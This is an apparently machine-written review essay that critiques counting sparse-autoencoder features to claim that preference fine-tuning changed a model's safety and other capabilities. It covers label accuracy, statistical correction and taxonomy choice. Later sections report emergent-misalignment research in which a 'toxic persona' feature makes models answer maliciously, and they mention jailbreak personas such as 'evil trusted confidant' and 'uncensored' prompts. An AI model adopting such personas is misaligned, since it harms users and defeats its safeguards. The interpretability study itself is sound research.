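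Detection scores can be too high if the inactive passages are chosen at random. A feature that is active only on requests about explosives would get a high score with the label "harmful requests", because random web text contains few harmful requests of any kind. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) therefore adds harder passages, where the feature is inactive but another feature with a similar direction is active. For the explosives feature, a request about poisons might be one. The study also has two language models write labels and test each other's.

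*SAGE* (2025) uses another test, in which a language model writes new sentences from the label alone. A sentence passes if it activates the feature at least half as strongly as the strongest known example. *SAEExplainer* (2026) gives two cases in which labels from Neuronpedia, a public website of features, failed a test of this kind. One label described instructions for web development, but the feature responded to the programming language Dart. The other described third-person singular verbs, but the feature responded to the word "Hates" in film titles.

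The first of these mistakes wouldn't change a count, because web development and Dart both belong under coding. The second would change it by putting a feature for one word in film titles under linguistic capabilities, and a labelling model given only the word "Hates" might have put the feature under safety. A detection score measures how well a label predicts a feature's activity, so it isn't a direct measure of the chance that the feature is in the right category.

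It is also unsafe to keep only the features with high scores. Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, scored about 250 features per experiment in each of two models, changing one part of the procedure at a time. For Pythia 160M, the average detection score stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four collections of text. But when only the random draw of example passages changed, lasting differences between features accounted for just 18% of the variation in scores in Pythia and 7% in the larger Apertus 8B. The ten best-scoring features in one draw overlapped with the ten best in another about as much as expected by chance. The average is therefore informative about a set of labels, but a cut-off on individual scores would remove a largely random selection of features.

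Even an accurate label can suggest that a feature covers more than it does. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) tested 2,061 features of Gemma 2 2B. For each feature, they had GPT-4.1-mini write ten texts similar to 15 that activate it, without using a label. Of the 1,347 features with label scores of at least 0.9, 82 were active on no more than half of the new texts, and 23 on no more than a fifth. To check whether the new texts were similar enough, people rated 62 that had failed to activate their feature, mixed in with genuine examples. The raters judged 79% of the failed texts and 83% of the genuine examples indistinguishable from the feature's known examples. A feature labelled "harmful requests" may therefore be inactive on most harmful requests and still add one to the count of safety features.

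### Labels from random networks

A labelling model can find a theme even in the features of an untrained network. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. They labelled 100 features from each SAE with Llama 3.1 70B and scored the labels mainly by "fuzzing", in which a language model is given passages with some tokens marked and judges whether the feature is active on those tokens.

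In many settings the random networks scored about as well as the trained ones, especially among larger models. As a control, the researchers gave each token a new random vector each time it occurred, and the scores fell to near chance. Apparently a network needs only to represent each word consistently for an SAE to find features that are easy to label.

Some labels sound much more sophisticated than the features are. In one randomised network, which can't write a sentence, a feature was active on the word "tasks" in two passages about a cryptocurrency and one about mitochondria. Its label began "Nouns mostly referring to tasks, responsibilities or jobs to be accomplished" and went on to mention professional contexts. Another feature was active on "Stark" in Starkville, Stark Raving Solutions and Tony Stark. Its label described people or entities with authority over something. The "tasks"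 feature could easily have counted as "professional communication" in the SimPO study's categories.

Heap and colleagues did find that features in the later layers of trained models were active on a wider variety of tokens, while those in random models stayed tied to one word or a few. The SimPO study used a middle layer of a trained model, so its features are probably more abstract than a feature for the word "tasks". A random network would still be a useful baseline. If 10% of its features were labelled as safety features, a 16% share in a trained model would be less impressive.

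In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomised parts of the SAE rather than the language model, Gemma 2 2B. In one version, each feature's direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. The researchers labelled 200 features from this restricted SAE and 200 from an ordinary one, then tested each label on 50 passages where the feature was active and 50 where it was inactive. The labels were right 88% of the time for the restricted SAE and 90% for the ordinary one.

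This restriction is milder than it sounds, because a direction that starts at right angles to a concept can still reach a similarity of 0.6 with it, and training was free to choose which texts activate each feature. When the researchers instead fixed the encoder, which largely determines where features are active, only about 30% of the features had labels that scored above 0.7. So the scores do respond to some kinds of randomness, but they hardly differ between two dictionaries with quite different directions, which are what a crosscoder compares. Korznikov and colleagues did not test crosscoders, and they present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves.

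### Reasoning, or the wording of reasoning

Labels for abstract abilities are the hardest to check, because texts that show an ability also tend to share certain phrases. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested this for reasoning in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* In each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, they took the 100 features whose activity differed most between worked solutions and ordinary web text. Other researchers had treated features chosen this way as reasoning features.

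The researchers first took a few of the tokens that each feature responds to most, such as "wait", and inserted them into ordinary text. Depending on the combination tested, between 45% and 90% of the features became measurably more active. For 248 of the features that didn't respond, Gemini 3 Pro proposed what the feature might be detecting, then tested the proposal by writing texts that contained no reasoning but should activate the feature, and by rewording real reasoning to make the feature inactive. It succeeded often enough that none of the 248 met the researchers' criteria for a genuine reasoning feature. Many responded to openings like "Let's break down" or to formal phrases like "We are given".

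The criteria are strict. Gemini had up to ten rounds to find counterexamples, and features for much simpler concepts might also fail after such a long search. Ma and colleagues add that a model could spread its reasoning over many features, none of which would pass alone. Their results are therefore little evidence about whether these models reason, but they are good evidence that a feature with a label like "reasoning" may only be responding to a few stock phrases.

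The same doubt applies to several of the SimPO study's categories. The study describes jailbreak detection as recognising patterns like "evil trusted confidant", a phrase from a well-known type of jailbreak prompt. Judging by top documents alone, a feature that is active only on that phrase would look the same as one that is active on every attempt to get around the model's rules. Token insertion would help to distinguish them. If adding the phrase to a harmless request activates the feature and a reworded jailbreak doesn't, the label "jailbreak detection" is too broad.

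### The case for automatic labels

Automatic labels are still worth using, because nobody can read the examples for a million features and people's labels are not obviously better. In tests by Paulo and colleagues, labels by Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were similar in quality to a person's. The fuzzing and detection scores for labels are rough but informative. When Paulo and colleagues had people rate how well 81 labels matched 700 passages, the rank correlation with these ratings was 0.69 for fuzzing and 0.59 for detection, where 1 would mean the same order.

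A label may also score low because it is based on the texts that activate the feature, when the feature's effect on the output is easier to describe. Paulo and colleagues describe a feature in Gemma 2 9B, the model in the SimPO study, that makes the model write words related to reputation. Its detection score was only 0.6 because the texts that activate it have no simple theme. They propose labelling such features by what happens when a researcher strengthens them, and scores based on these effects do distinguish a trained SAE from a random one. This doesn't always help, because Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues found in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) that a feature with a clear label can have weak or inconsistent effects on the output.

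The best argument for counting is that it doesn't need labels to be as accurate as other uses do. A label can be vague or slightly wrong as long as the feature ends up in the right category. Some errors also cancel out, as when the count leaves out one safety feature but wrongly includes another feature. The extent to which they cancel can be calculated.

### From wrong labels to wrong shares

Let $p$ be the true share of safety features. The sensitivity, $Se$, is the probability that a safety feature ends up in the safety category. The specificity, $Sp$, is the probability that any other feature stays out of it. The observed share $q$ consists of the safety features that the labels catch and the others that they let in by mistake:

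$$q = Se\,p + (1-Sp)(1-p)$$

Collecting the terms in $p$ gives $q=(Se+Sp-1)\,p+(1-Sp)$, and so

$$p=\frac{q+Sp-1}{Se+Sp-1}$$

This is the Rogan-Gladen correction, from a 1978 paper. Epidemiologists use it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to language models that grade answers. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* explains that the correction fails if $Se+Sp=1$. Safety features would then be no more likely than other features to be put in the safety category, so the observed share would give no information about the true share.

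Nobody has published $Se$ and $Sp$ for the SimPO study's labels, so any values are assumptions. Suppose $Se=0.8$ and $Sp=0.9$. If 16.1% of the features are truly safety features, the labels correctly place 12.9% of all features in the safety category and wrongly place another 8.4% there, for an observed share of 21.3%. This share is too high even though the labels miss a fifth of the safety features, because there are about five times as many other features that could be mislabelled.

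The published safety shares are 16.1% for the instruction-tuned model and 21.3% for the SimPO model. If two models had the same true share, labelling errors of this size on one list and none on the other would therefore produce almost exactly the published gap. Perfect labels are unrealistic, but a smaller difference in accuracy has nearly the same effect, as the last row of the table shows.

| Labels (first model; second model) | True shares | Observed shares | Observed change |
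|---|---|---|---|
| Equally accurate: $Se$ 0.8, $Sp$ 0.9 for both | 10% and 20% | 17% and 24% | +41% |
| Perfect; $Se$ 0.8, $Sp$ 0.9 | 16.1% and 16.1% | 16.1% and 21.3% | +32% |
| $Se$ 0.8 for both; $Sp$ 0.95 and 0.89 | 16.1% and 16.1% | 17.1% and 22.1% | +29% |

In the first row, the labels are equally accurate for both models. Label errors then multiply the gap between the shares by $Se+Sp-1$, here 0.7, so a true doubling looks like an increase of 41%. If the labels in the SimPO study had $Se=0.8$ and $Sp=0.9$ for both models, the corrected shares would be 8.7% and 16.2%, an increase of 87%. The real change in safety would then be larger than the published one. But the correction divides both the gap and its standard error by 0.7, so the change would be no more significant than before.

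If the accuracy differs, the labels can create a gap on their own. For two models with the same true share,

$$q_2-q_1=(Se_2-Se_1)\,p+(Sp_1-Sp_2)(1-p)$$

If the true share is 16%, a one-point difference in specificity changes the gap by 0.84 percentage points, and a one-point difference in sensitivity changes it by 0.16. A difference in specificity of a little over 6 points would produce the published gap of 5.3 points. On the SimPO model's list of 89 features, that is about five extra features in the wrong category.

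In the smallest categories, false members can outnumber real ones. One of the SimPO model's 89 features is labelled "hallucination detection". If the specificity for that category were 0.98, we would expect nearly two features to get that label by mistake even if the model had no real ones. The correction would then give an estimated share of about −1%. *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies* (Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos, 2020) notes that negative estimates are common with this method. A negative estimate here would mean that the data can't distinguish one hallucination feature from none.

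### Why the accuracy might differ

Specificity can differ between the two lists even though the same language model labelled both with the same prompt. It is an average over all the features outside a category, so it depends on what those features are. Suppose that on both lists Claude wrongly puts a quarter of role-play features under safety, because many jailbreak prompts involve role-play, and does the same with one in twenty of the other non-safety features. If role-play makes up 10% of the non-safety features on one list and 30% on the other, the specificities are 0.93 and 0.89.

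The features may also differ in how easy they are to label. Paulo and Belrose found that features that reappear with other random seeds tend to get better labels, so a list with more features that don't reappear will have more labelling mistakes. Fine-tuning could have a similar effect if it adds features for style or tone, which are harder to recognise from a few documents than a topic is. The categories may also suit the SimPO model better, since Boughorbel and colleagues describe them as a taxonomy of that model's features.

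None of this shows that the accuracy of the labels did differ, or that any difference favoured the SimPO model. A difference could equally have hidden a real increase in safety features.

### Correcting the count by hand

The error in a language model's count can be estimated by having a person label a random sample of the features and comparing the two sets of labels. *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (2023) develops this idea for social scientists under the name design-based supervised learning. Suppose a person labels 30 of the 89 SimPO features and finds five safety features among them, where Claude found seven. Each of the 30 represents about three of the 89, so Claude's total of 19 safety features is too high by about six, and the corrected count is about 13. This works even if Claude's labels are poor, as long as the sample is random and the person's labels are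 right. On 18 text-classification tasks, the method gave estimates with little bias and intervals that contained the true value about as often as they should.

Prediction-powered inference is a close relative. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) gives the formula for a refined version, PPI++:

$$\hat p=\bar Y_{\text{hand}}+\lambda\,(q_{\text{all}}-q_{\text{hand}})$$

Here $\bar Y_{\text{hand}}$ is the share of the sample that the person labelled as safety, $q_{\text{hand}}$ is the share of the same sample that the language model labelled as safety, and $q_{\text{all}}$ is the share of the whole list that the language model labelled as safety. The weight $\lambda$ depends on how well the person's labels and the language model's labels agree. If the language model's labels are useless, $\lambda$ is near zero and the estimate depends almost entirely on the hand labels.

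The alternative is to estimate $Se$ and $Sp$ from the sample and use the Rogan-Gladen correction, but this needs enough examples both inside and outside the category. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used 164 hand-labelled pairs to correct a language model's judgements of whether points from different reviews were similar. The model recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones, and the final intervals included the uncertainty in both rates. That sample is larger than either list in the SimPO study. A random 30 of the 89 SimPO features would contain about five safety features, far too few to estimate $Se$. Using the error rates from the other model's list would save work, but *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* points out that this assumes the labeller is equally accurate on both lists, which is in doubt.

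The corrections help little with lists this short. With the error rates assumed above, hand-labelling 30 SimPO features would give a standard error of about 5.5 percentage points without Claude's labels and 4.2 points with them. If a person also labelled 30 of the instruction-tuned model's features, the standard error of the gap between the models would be about 6 points, larger than the gap itself. Labelling all 201 classified features by hand makes more sense, and would take one person about 34 hours at ten minutes per feature. The corrections would help more with lists of thousands of features, where Claude's labels would reduce the number of hand labels needed for a given precision by about 40%.

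All these methods treat the hand labels as correct, but a person who reads only the top documents will make many of the same mistakes as Claude. Labellers should see passages from the feature's whole range of activation strengths, with the active tokens marked, along with similar passages on which the feature is inactive. They shouldn't know which model a feature came from. Having two people label each feature would double the work, but it would show how often careful readers disagree about whether a feature is a safety feature.

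## How the choice of categories shapes the result

Someone has to choose the categories, even if every label is correct. Boughorbel and colleagues began with categories from linguistics, such as word formation, syntax and discourse, but found them too narrow to separate functions like hallucination detection and content moderation. They then used the 30 categories and seven classes that Claude 3 Opus produced, and present these as a taxonomy of the SimPO model's features.

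Linguistic categories can work well for other purposes. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Map Brain-LLM Alignment onto Cortical Semantic Topography*, sorted the features of two language models into semantic, syntactic, lexical, prediction and "other" to find out which kind best predicts brain activity in people listening to stories. Semantic features predicted it best. If the SimPO study had used these five categories, it might have reported a rise in syntactic features, but it could not have reported a rise in safety features.

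### Regrouping the same features

Some of the 30 categories are hard to tell apart. "Hallucination detection" includes recognising factual inaccuracies in the model's output, and "factual verification" includes checking whether claims agree with the information provided, so a feature for statements that contradict a source would fit either. The first category fell by 68.5%, from four features to one, and the second rose by 88.8%, from two to three. If the two were merged, the combined category would fall by 16%, from six features to four.

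Formatting has the same problem. A feature active on "answer in a table with three columns" could go under instruction following, template following or structured output generation. The first two rose by 151.7% and the third fell by 37.1%, but the three categories together have 12 features in each model. The table uses the counts reconstructed earlier.

| Grouping | Instruction-tuned | SimPO | Change in share |
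|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination detection | 4 | 1 | −68.5% |
| with factual verification | 6 | 4 | −16.1% |
| Template following | 2 | 4 | +151.7% |
| with structured output | 10 | 8 | +0.7% |
| with structured output and instruction following | 12 | 12 | +25.8% |
| Specialized capabilities | 32 | 21 | −17.4% |
| without model self-reference | 23 | 17 | −7.0% |
| Safety and content moderation | 18 | 19 | +32.8% |
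| with hallucination detection and model self-reference | 31 | 24 | −2.6% |

The last row broadens the definition of safety to include honesty. This adds the features for fabricated information and for describing the model's own nature and limits, and it turns the reported gain into a small loss. All these regroupings were easy to find once the counts were known, so none of them gives a better estimate than the published one.

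The name of a class can also mislead. Boughorbel and colleagues summarise the 17.4% fall in specialized capabilities as a decline in code and maths, possibly a shift towards general conversation. But the class has no category for maths. Its seven categories cover code, business writing, explanations for learners, fiction, role-play, editing and the model's descriptions of itself (self-reference). The class lost 11 features, including five from self-reference (9 to 4) and three from code (7 to 4).

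### Level of detail, overlaps and leftovers

The abstract of the SimPO study takes its percentages from two levels of the taxonomy. The figures for safety and multilingual ability describe whole classes, while the other three describe single categories. The "multilingual" class also includes grammar and style analysis. If the abstract had used classes throughout, instruction following would have been counted within a class that fell by 13.5%.

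Another option is to have no fixed list of categories. *Reviving Your MNEME* (2025), which also compares models with crosscoders, uses a language model to condense each feature's description to a word or two, such as "religion". This avoids forcing features into categories that don't fit, but "religion" and "faith" could end up as separate categories.

The SimPO study puts each feature in exactly one category, although some plausibly belong in two. For example, a feature for jailbreaks that use role-play could count as safety or as role-play. Suppose three of the instruction-tuned model's role-play features also respond to jailbreaks, and none of the SimPO model's do. Allowing a second label would raise the instruction-tuned model's safety count from 18 to 21 and cut the published gain from 32.8% to 13.9%. An analyst can also split a feature between categories, for example 0.6 to safety and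 0.4 to role-play, and add up the fractions. Guo and colleagues tried this kind of probabilistic assignment, and the ranking of their categories did not change.

A set of categories also needs a place for features that fit none of the others. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) fine-tuned the small model Gemma 3 1B on four tasks and looked for the SAE features that training disturbed most. GPT-5.4-mini sorted these into six named categories or a seventh, "Collateral", the default for features unrelated to any ability of an assistant. After the model was trained to call software tools, 42.5% of the disturbed features at a late layer were Collateral when the SAE dictionary had 16,384 features, but only 12% were when it had 262,144. The combined share of the named categories therefore rose from 57.5% to 88% for the same fine-tuned model. These percentages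 are based on only 40 and 50 features respectively, and the trend was less consistent at an early layer.

Leftover categories are also hard to apply consistently. Two graduate students checked the categories in Guo and colleagues' study. Agreement, measured by kappa (0 is chance level and 1 is perfect), was between 0.74 and 0.83 for the four substantive categories but 0.58 for "other".

In the SimPO study, two of the instruction-tuned model's 113 features and three of the SimPO model's 92 are not assigned to a class. If the SimPO model's three were safety features and the instruction-tuned model's two were not, the gain in safety features would be 50%. If instead the two were safety features and the three were not, the gain would be 17%.

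### What geneticists compare their lists with

Biologists have a similar problem when an experiment gives them a list of genes that became more or less active. To summarise the list, they look up each gene in a catalogue such as the Gene Ontology, which groups genes by function, and test whether any category appears more often than expected. This is over-representation analysis. The enrichment of a category is

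$$E=\frac{k/n}{K/N}$$

where $k$ of the $n$ genes on the list belong to the category, as do $K$ of the $N$ genes in a background list.

The choice of background can change the result a great deal. Wijesooriya, Jadaan and colleagues (2022), in *Urgent need for consistent standards in functional enrichment analysis*, used data from liver cells in which the experiment detected 15,635 of 39,297 known genes. If 100 of 1,000 changed genes belonged to a category of 1,000 genes, all of them detected, the enrichment would be 1.6 against the detected genes and 3.9 against all known genes. But most known genes were not detected, so they could not have been on the list of changed genes. Across seven datasets, the results with the wrong background were on average only 44% similar to the correct ones. Of 197 published analyses, eight described an appropriate background.

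The SimPO study has no background list, but the live features of each crosscoder would be a natural choice. Suppose safety features made up 15% of the live features in the instruction-tuned model's crosscoder and 20% in the SimPO model's. Both lists would then have an enrichment of 1.07, and the difference between the models would disappear. Labelling a thousand random features from each crosscoder would be enough to estimate these percentages well.

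Knowing how common each category is in the whole dictionary would help in interpreting Chopra's results too. Code was the largest category among the late-layer features disturbed by training on maths problems (five of 20) and by training on logical inference (four of 10). Chopra suggests that fine-tuning repurposes code features as general scaffolding. But if 30% of the dictionary's features were about code, a random selection would contain a similar share. Chopra categorised only the disturbed features, so there is nothing to compare them with.

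Some software for over-representation analysis creates a related error by dropping every gene without a category from the background. Ziemann, Schroeter and Bora (2024), in *Two subtle problems with overrepresentation analysis*, found that restoring these genes increased the number of significant categories by 31% to 94% in six of seven datasets. The effect was worse with catalogues that cover fewer genes. Leaving uncategorised features out of the total should cause the same kind of distortion.

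The standard advice to geneticists is now to use only detectable genes as the background, correct for the number of categories tested and describe both choices. Some geneticists also repeat the test with different backgrounds. *A gene set collection of human RBP target genes* used three, and the same set of genes ranked first each time.

One method for nested categories tests each category relative to its parent. *Elucidating the identity of resistance mechanisms to prednisolone exposure* used it on leukaemia cells because the ordinary test tends to flag specific categories merely because a broader one is over-represented. In the SimPO study, instruction following makes up 2 of 16 user-interaction features in one model and 4 of 11 in the other. Its share of the class nearly triples while the class shrinks, so the two published changes are compatible. With so few features, though, the difference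 in share could easily be chance (p = 0.19 by Fisher's exact test).

### Drawing the boundaries before or after the count

Geographers call their version the modifiable areal unit problem. Wong (2004), in *The Modifiable Areal Unit Problem (MAUP)*, divides it into a scale effect, from using larger or smaller areas, and a zoning effect, from moving the boundaries. In the 2000 census, 69% of Washington, D.C., residents were non-white. The average of the percentages for the city's 188 census tracts was 72%, but for its 27 zip code areas it was 56%.

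Moving one category between classes has a similar effect to moving a boundary. Instruction following could reasonably belong to format and structure control, since it includes detecting formatting requirements. Moving it there from user interaction would change the increase in format and structure control from 4.9% to 25.8%, and the fall in user interaction from 13.5% to 37.1%.

The choice of boundaries can distort the result much more if the person drawing them can see the data. Huang (2026), in *A Unified Theory of Scale*, simulated two variables with a correlation of +0.35 and grouped 400 small areas into 20 connected zones. Depending on the grouping, the correlation across zones ranged from −0.95 to +1.00. Huang also proved that three zones are enough to produce any correlation if the boundaries may depend on the data, the map is finely divisible, and the variables are not exactly linearly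 related. If the boundaries are fixed independently of the data, the expected correlation stays within limits that depend on how the variables are related at different spatial scales.

These theorems are about correlations, but counts are just as easy to manipulate. The SimPO study lists five categories with large increases: sexual content filtering, template following, instruction following, multilingual processing and factual verification. Someone could combine them into a class called "handling requests correctly", which would have 15 features in the instruction-tuned model and 23 in the SimPO model, an increase of 93% with p = 0.025. The same test on the seven published classes gave p = 0.90.

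Boughorbel and colleagues didn't do this, but a taxonomy built from the SimPO model's features isn't independent of the data either. If the SimPO model happens to have four features for templates, they may be enough to prompt a separate category, and the instruction-tuned model will tend to have fewer features in it. A theme with four features in the instruction-tuned model and none in the SimPO model might never become a category. The DPO comparison is less exposed to this bias because it reused the same seven classes, and all 109 DPO features fitted into them.

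Geographers' usual remedy is to repeat the analysis with many sets of boundaries. In *Incorporating geography into a new generalized theoretical and statistical framework*, Tuson, Yap and colleagues (2019) call this the minimum standard where no general solution is available, but they cite a review that found only about 1% of papers using such data acknowledged the problem. They divided Perth, Australia, into areas of about 10,000 people in 100 different ways and mapped where emergency visits for mental health were unusually common. A neighbourhood in a high-rate area on one map had, on average, a 65% chance of being in a high-rate area on another.

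*Geographic distribution of vestibular schwannomas in West Scotland between 2000-2015*, a study of tumours on the nerve for hearing and balance, regrouped postcode districts at random 200 times. Each time, the researchers picked ten districts at random and assigned every other district to the nearest of them. Feature labels could be regrouped in the same way if a language model first placed them in a space where similar descriptions are close together. If the safety features' gain persisted across most random groupings, it would be unlikely to depend on the category boundaries Claude chose.

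### What makes a taxonomy credible

Some taxonomy is unavoidable, because even a plain list of 205 labels divides the features according to which properties the labelling model named. Most readers will find categories based on capabilities more useful than syntax and discourse. Different results at different levels aren't always a fault. Wong notes that some geographers expect them, because different processes operate at different scales.

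There is also evidence that language models find much the same themes when they repeat the task. In *Your thoughts tell who you are* (2025), a language model built a taxonomy of the differences between two models' reasoning five times, with a different random seed each time. The runs produced 93 categories in total. Most of the themes these categories formed appeared in at least four runs, and only one appeared in a single run. Stability also depends on the procedure. *How Well Do LLMs Generate Taxonomies in the SE Domain?* (2026) repeated the construction of software-engineering taxonomies five times and compared the results with taxonomies made by people. The match varied less between repetitions with a method that groups descriptions by numerical similarity and relies less on the language model.

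However, the counts can differ between runs even when the themes stay the same. One run could have a single category for truthfulness, while another has separate categories for hallucination and verification. As the regrouping above shows, the measured changes would then be very different.

Guo and colleagues used a more careful procedure. They took five subcategories of meaning, such as emotion and space, from three earlier neuroscience research programmes. Before looking at the SAE results, they wrote down which brain regions each subcategory should match. The students who checked GPT-4's classifications changed the category of 11% of the features it had classified as semantic. The researchers then repeated the analysis with two alternative sets of subcategories and found similar patterns.

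To compare two models, an analyst could build the taxonomy from a random sample of features from both crosscoders, without knowing which model each feature came from. The analyst would fix the definitions before sorting the exclusive features. Other people or language models could independently build two or three more taxonomies, and the analyst would then report the lowest and highest change across all the taxonomies for each claim. The analyst would also need to decide in advance what counts as safety in each taxonomy, because otherwise they could still choose the most favourable match.

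Tuson and colleagues recommend using the smallest meaningful unit whenever possible, which here is the individual feature. A study of about 200 features can list each feature's label, category and model, so readers who disagree with a category boundary can move it and recount.

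## What a feature shows about a capability

Suppose the counts were exact. The dictionaries are perfect, the labels and categories are right, and the SimPO model really does have four features for following instructions where the instruction-tuned model has two. The conclusion that SimPO made the model better at following instructions would still depend on two premises:

1. A model with more features in a category represents more about that category.
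2. A model that represents more about something is more capable at it.

Boughorbel and colleagues state neither premise, but they need both in order to present their percentages as changes in capabilities.

### What a capability is

A capability is what a model can do on a defined range of tasks under defined conditions. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) gives a formal version of this idea:

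$$f|_A \approx g$$

A model $f$ has capability $g$ over a domain $A$ if its outputs on inputs from $A$ roughly match those of $g$. For instruction following, $A$ could be requests to answer in under 50 words, and $g$ an ideal assistant that always keeps to the limit. The model must also succeed because it follows the instruction. A model that gives short answers to everything would keep to the limit by coincidence, so a fair test would also include requests for long answers.

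A model may fail a test of a capability it has. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) borrows a distinction from cognitive science between competence, the underlying capacity, and performance, the display of that capacity on a particular occasion. A base model may be unable to answer in the format a test requires but still give the correct completion a higher probability than the wrong one. This is a good reason to examine a model's internals as well as its answers.

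*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* also describes a definition that suits internal evidence better. By this definition, a model is capable of addition if it contains any circuit (a set of connected parts that carry out a computation) that can add, even if that circuit is never active. But a feature that is active on sums shows at most that the model recognises sums. To show that the model can add, someone would have to find the parts that turn two numbers into their total.

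Psychologists have argued for decades about what a test of an ability measures. In *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, Freiesleben (2026) applies three of their answers to language models. On the causal account, a test measures an ability only if the ability exists inside the test-taker and causes the scores. On the inferential account, what matters is whether the evidence supports the conclusions people draw from the scores. The nomological account, which Freiesleben prefers, defines an ability by its expected relations to tasks and to other abilities. Reasoning scores, for example, should rise with scores for working memory and be unrelated to scores for emotional intelligence.

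Feature counting fits the causal account best, since it is a way to look for the ability inside the model. However, Freiesleben argues that interpretability researchers have mostly found mechanisms for narrow things, such as a particular landmark or addition, and have not yet robustly linked internal structures to complex abilities like reasoning. On the other two accounts, a feature count is another test score, and researchers still have to establish what it measures.

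### Recognising, refusing and complying

Sexual content filtering grew more than any other safety category in the SimPO study, from five features to seven. The name suggests that the model blocks something. But the definition given by Boughorbel and colleagues covers only detecting explicit requests and identifying taboo or non-consensual themes. Declining a request belongs to a separate category, "request refusal mechanisms". A feature that is active on sexual requests could be evidence of any of four things:

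- **Representing the topic.** The model's activations contain information about sex, perhaps enough to tell anatomy from romance.
- **Detecting it.** Some internal signal reliably separates sexual requests from other requests.
- **Acting on it.** The signal changes the reply, which could mean a refusal, a warning or an explicit story.
- **Acting on it well.** The model refuses what it should refuse and still answers a question about contraception.

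A filter needs the last of these. The two extra features are equally compatible with better filtering and with a greater willingness to write erotica, because both require the model to recognise what the user wants.

Detecting harm and refusing requests can be quite separate inside a model. In OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS, *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) found a direction that clearly separates harmful requests from harmless ones. That direction is nearly at right angles to the refusal direction (cosine similarity 0.16). *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) reports something similar for a multilingual mixture-of-experts model. The model's middle layers detect harm in much the same way in English and several Indian languages, though the signal is stronger in English. Its late layers produce refusals along a different direction. The model can therefore detect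 harm in every language and still refuse more reliably in some than in others.

The SimPO study used layer 20 of Gemma 2's 42 layers. If Gemma 2 is organised the same way, a dictionary for that layer will tend to contain features for detecting harmful requests and miss much of what produces the refusal.

A feature can even do the opposite of what its category suggests. The clearest cases come from research on emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code or wrong medical advice, makes it behave maliciously in unrelated conversations. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, traced this in GPT-4o largely to one "toxic persona" feature. Strengthening the feature made ordinary GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character, and weakening it suppressed the malicious answers of the models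 trained on bad examples.

The same feature activates strongly on jailbreak prompts that tell the model to adopt a persona. Someone who read only the texts that activate it could reasonably put it in the SimPO study's jailbreak detection category, which would add one to the count of safety features.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found a similar feature in Gemma 3 27B that is active on attempts to turn the assistant "uncensored" or "evil". When they strengthened it, 62% of answers were misaligned, compared with at most 35% after training on bad advice. They also found features that make a model safer but would probably not count as safety features. In a version of Gemma 2 9B trained on bad medical advice, strengthening a feature for "polite uncertainty markers" cut misaligned answers from 27.5% to 1.25%. That feature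 might well count as linguistic under the SimPO taxonomy.

Artificially strengthening a feature can push it beyond its normal range, so these experiments show what a feature can cause, but not necessarily what it usually does. They still show that a label based on input texts doesn't reveal whether a feature makes the model safer or more dangerous.

### Do more features mean more representation?

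The first premise fails if the extra features only store the same information less efficiently. Suppose model A has a single feature whose strength shows how explicit a request is, with eight distinguishable levels. Model B has three features, for mild, moderate and extreme requests. At most one of them is active at a time, always at the same strength, so together they distinguish four cases, including "none". Model B therefore represents less information about explicitness than model A, despite having three times as many features.

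Splitting can also increase the number of features in a list without any change in the model. Hoang and colleagues show how much this number can vary when the model and the task stay the same. They used three published dictionaries for one layer of Gemma 2 2B, each with about 65,000 features: a ReLU dictionary (the older design), a TopK dictionary, and a Matryoshka dictionary (a variant of BatchTopK).

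One task was to change which country the model assigns to a city without changing other facts, such as the city's language. An automatic procedure selected the features needed for this change, choosing 12,900 from the ReLU dictionary, 3,654 from the Matryoshka dictionary and 2,828 from the TopK dictionary. The largest count is more than four times the smallest, even though all three dictionaries describe the same model with the same knowledge of cities.

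Hoang and colleagues also used four tasks that depend on information in the prompt, such as completing an invented rule ("every storpist is a stopin"). For these tasks, they selected features that were active on at least 90% of the examples. They then removed all the selected features at once and tested the model on examples it had previously answered correctly, so accuracy before the removal was 100%.

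| Task | ReLU: features (accuracy without them) | TopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying a word from earlier in the prompt | 5 (95.7%) | 5 (65.1%) | 4 (64.3%) |
| Choosing the label for a set of words | 25 (76.5%) | 9 (18.4%) | 14 (19.9%) |
| Completing an invented rule | 78 (71.3%) | 22 (47.1%) | 20 (17.9%) |
| Translating a word | 27 (89.9%) | 14 (72.9%) | 16 (66.0%) |

In every task, the ReLU dictionary had the most features or tied for the most, and removing them did the least damage. Removing 78 ReLU features for rule completion left the model with 71% accuracy, while removing 20 Matryoshka features left it with 18%. One possible reason is that other ReLU features carry much of the same information.

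Hoang and colleagues warn that raw counts are hard to compare across dictionary types, because the types differ in when their features are active and how many are active at once. The SimPO study avoids this source of variation by using the same type for both models. But the first premise is about what a count means, and across dictionary types the count changes a great deal while the model's representation stays the same.

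### From representation to ability

The second premise can fail because a model may represent something without using it, or may get better at a task without representing anything new.

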